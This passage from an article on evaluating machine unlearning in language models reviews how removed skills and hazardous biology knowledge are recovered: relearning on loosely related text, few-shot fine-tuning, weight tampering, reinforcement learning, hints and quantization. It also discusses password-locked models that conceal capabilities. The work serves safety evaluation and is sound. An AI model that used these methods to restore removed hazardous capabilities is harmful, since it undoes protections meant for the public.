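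Training on one mathematical topic and testing on another doesn't show whether a skill was hidden or newly learned either. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on an easily recognisable subset of problems, and this unlocked good performance on the others. If an unlearned model gets better at geometry after training on algebra, the training may have unlocked geometry skills it still had. But the model may also have learned algebra that helps with geometry, as a beginner would.

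The never-trained model shows how much a model with no earlier skill would learn from the same training. In the invented example, it solves 13 per cent of the problems after 100 steps, and the unlearned model solves 56 per cent. New learning can plausibly explain about 13 of those 56 points, which leaves about 43 for whatever survived unlearning. Without the never-trained model's curve, a developer could attribute all or none of the 56 points to hidden skill.

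The comparison also accounts for what ordinary text teaches about numbers, because both models benefit from it. If that knowledge makes mathematics quick to learn, an unlearned model can pass the test and still offer little protection against anyone who has the weights and retrains it.

### When nobody can train a comparison model

The developer of a large open model could train a version without mathematics, but hardly anyone who downloads the model could. There are three weaker substitutes.

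The most direct comparison is with a similar model that is bad at mathematics, such as an early checkpoint of the same model or a model from a family whose developers used little mathematical text. It should match the unlearned model on the retain tests, because a generally weaker model may learn mathematics more slowly, but such a match will be hard to find. The developer can also try the unlearning method on a small model and compare the result with another small model trained without mathematics, as Lee and colleagues did. This tests the method, though a larger model may behave differently.

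Another option is to train the model on too little data to teach it the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues found that on tasks with long answers, including the MATH problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of a locked model's performance, though one solution couldn't teach competition mathematics. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries so little information.

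If four worked solutions raise an unlearned model's score on new problems from 2 to 60 per cent, the skill was evidently there already. No improvement is very weak evidence that the skill is gone, because drawing it out may take 40 solutions. Password-locked models are also an easy case for these tests, because they have to keep the whole skill intact for prompts with the password, while unlearning may leave only fragments.

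The last substitute is training data that doesn't contain the skill. For example, Yi-6B's GSM8K score recovered after the model was trained on abstracts and code.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied this approach for knowledge. They made two models unlearn hazardous biology and cyber security, then fine-tuned them on general paragraphs based on public articles. They made sure that none of these paragraphs answered a test question. GPT-4 scored the models' written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original models scored 5.92 (Zephyr-7B) and 3.69 (Llama-3-8B). The other scores, after unlearning and then after relearning, were:

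| Unlearning method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 → 6.20 | 2.41 → 4.00 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 → 6.13 | 1.00 → 3.03 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 2.19 → 6.14 | 2.61 → 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 → 4.97 | 1.38 → 3.47 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 → 5.87 | 1.06 → 3.43 |

Most of the scores returned to or near their original level. But the scores measure answer quality, and the printed example from the unlearned model is garbled, so some of the improvement may only mean that the models could write sentences again.

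Their experiment with a Harry Potter novel is stronger evidence that unlearned text can remain in the model. They trained a model until it could recite an excerpt, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about three characters, written by GPT-4. They scored how closely the model's text matched the original wording, with 1 as a perfect match. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.19 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 0.78 after relearning. General facts about the characters couldn't have taught the model the novel's exact words. However, the test used only 15 passages, and the score recovered less with some other unlearning methods, reaching 0.44 with SCRUB, for example.

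Hu and colleagues used strings of first names to study why this works. They trained a model to recite the strings, some of which repeated the pair "Anthony Mark", and then made it unlearn them. They retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared. When the original strings contained the pair seven times, the model completed it in every test after 17 steps of relearning. With three repetitions it did so in 23 per cent of tests, and with one repetition it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them.

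The steps of a mathematical solution are linked in a similar way. Retraining a model to write "7 − 3 = 4" may also bring back "4 × 12 = 48", which usually follows steps of that kind.

The relearning text has to resemble the forgotten material in some way. In the test with names, text that ended in "Anthony" restored the forgotten pair every time when the rest was in English, but in only 9 per cent of cases when the rest was in Japanese. English women's names restored it in 20 per cent of cases, and gibberish in 9 per cent.

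In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), relearning texts with a similar sentence structure to the forget set restored more of the forgotten material than texts on the same subject. For mathematics, this suggests relearning on questions with step-by-step answers that involve no calculation, such as working out which of several events caused another. If GSM8K accuracy then rises sharply, the training can't have taught the model to multiply. The training may still have repaired the model's ability to write a solution, so the developer should check how many answers were readable before relearning.

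### Tampering with weights and activations

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to bring out a skill by changing the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared such changes with attacks that alter only the prompt. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They tested eight checkpoints from each method and one published model, 65 models in all.

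Five of their attacks searched for effective prompts. The other six tampered with the model. Two of these added a disturbance to its internal vectors, one deleted weights, and three fine-tuned it, either on biology papers or on ordinary Wikipedia text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best checkpoint of each method, in per cent:

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
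|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J (projects activations) | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Several methods look almost perfect under the prompt attacks, but tampering restores most of the lost accuracy in every model except TAR's. TAR's models had difficulty producing fluent text, so Che and colleagues don't count the models' resistance to tampering as a success.

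All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues did not test a never-trained model for comparison, but it is hard to believe that so few biology papers could raise such a model's accuracy this much.

The different attacks tended to succeed on the same models. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their success, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. The results of disturbing the vectors, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text all helped to predict which models a prompt attack would break. However, all 65 models came from the same original model, and most were checkpoints from the same few training runs, so they are far from independent evidence. The results may not hold for mathematics.

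### Rewarding correct answers

A developer can also try to restore mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which MAST used to train its model. A program checks the final answers, so the model never sees a worked solution. If accuracy rises quickly, the model probably still knew the steps.

This test works only if the model occasionally succeeds, because it learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, about 15 per cent of the problems (1 − 0.99¹⁶) produce at least one correct solution to reinforce. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, only about one problem in 600 does. To raise the chance, the developer can start with easier problems, such as 4 × 12.

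Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their locked models for cases where good demonstrations are unavailable. They first trained the models on poor demonstrations, then rewarded good answers. This often restored most of the hidden performance if the poor demonstrations were good enough to start from. Reinforcement learning was less dependable than training on good solutions, so its failure to restore a skill is weak evidence that the skill is gone.

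A higher score after reinforcement learning can have causes other than hidden skill. The model may guess correctly, or it may learn the right format for answers it was already calculating correctly, so the developer should count format errors separately. Long reinforcement learning may also create new abilities, so a long run needs the same comparison with a model never trained on the domain as other relearning tests. In a short run, a rise from 1 to 60 per cent would be hard to explain without hidden skill.

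### Worked examples, hints and rounding

Some tests need no training. The simplest is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, which can show the model what kind of answer to write. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if it shows that capability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. A request to translate like a professional is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. By this rule, a solved problem about roses is a reasonable prompt for the bakery problem, while a page that explains subtraction and multiplication may not be.

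Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, show how much this distinction matters. They made three open models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, by rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Then they set programming problems that required it. The models could run code and revise their solutions after feedback. The average share of successful attempts, in per cent, was:

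| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

The step-by-step hints explain the algorithm, so the last column mostly measures whether the models can still program. The first column is harder to interpret. All three models recovered Kadane's algorithm, a short method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in more than 80 per cent of attempts, but they may have remembered it rather than worked it out again. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the success rate as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent algorithms.

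A failure to recover a skill is also ambiguous. There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without a hint. But when Zhao and colleagues prevented models from writing words related to an algorithm's name, without changing any weights, success rates fell by 19 to 39 per cent, so a model can evidently fail to find a method because it can't name it.

Reducing the numerical precision of the weights is another quick test. Developers often round weights to save memory, and this can undo the small changes made by unlearning. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.43 to 0.41 and the rounded model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. Che and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others showing that unlearning can be fragile in this way. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, however, lower precision restored almost nothing. Anyone who plans to release a compressed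 model should run the test on the version they release.

### Models that outsiders can't alter

One objection is that these tests are too strict for the bank, whose customers can only type questions. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing information if a model makes it hard enough to reach. Hu and colleagues mention filtering prompts as a simple defence against their attack. The results for RR support the objection. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 66 per cent, but the best prompt attack reached only 28 per cent, close to guessing.

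Che and colleagues reply that tests with prompts can only show the worst behaviour found so far. They compare testing a model by tampering with it to designing a building for several times its expected load. In their experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models. The same was true of 60 models when the UK AI Security Institute used its own attacks, which the other researchers couldn't see. A model that withstands fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand prompts too, but one that fails the test may still be safe if users can only send it prompts.

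The bank can reasonably accept a failed relearning test if varied prompts, repeated attempts and questions in other languages don't draw the removed skill out of its assistant. The bank would need to reconsider if it let business customers fine-tune the assistant on their own documents. Fine-tuning services let people change a model without having its weights, and Hu and colleagues list them as one way to carry out a relearning attack.
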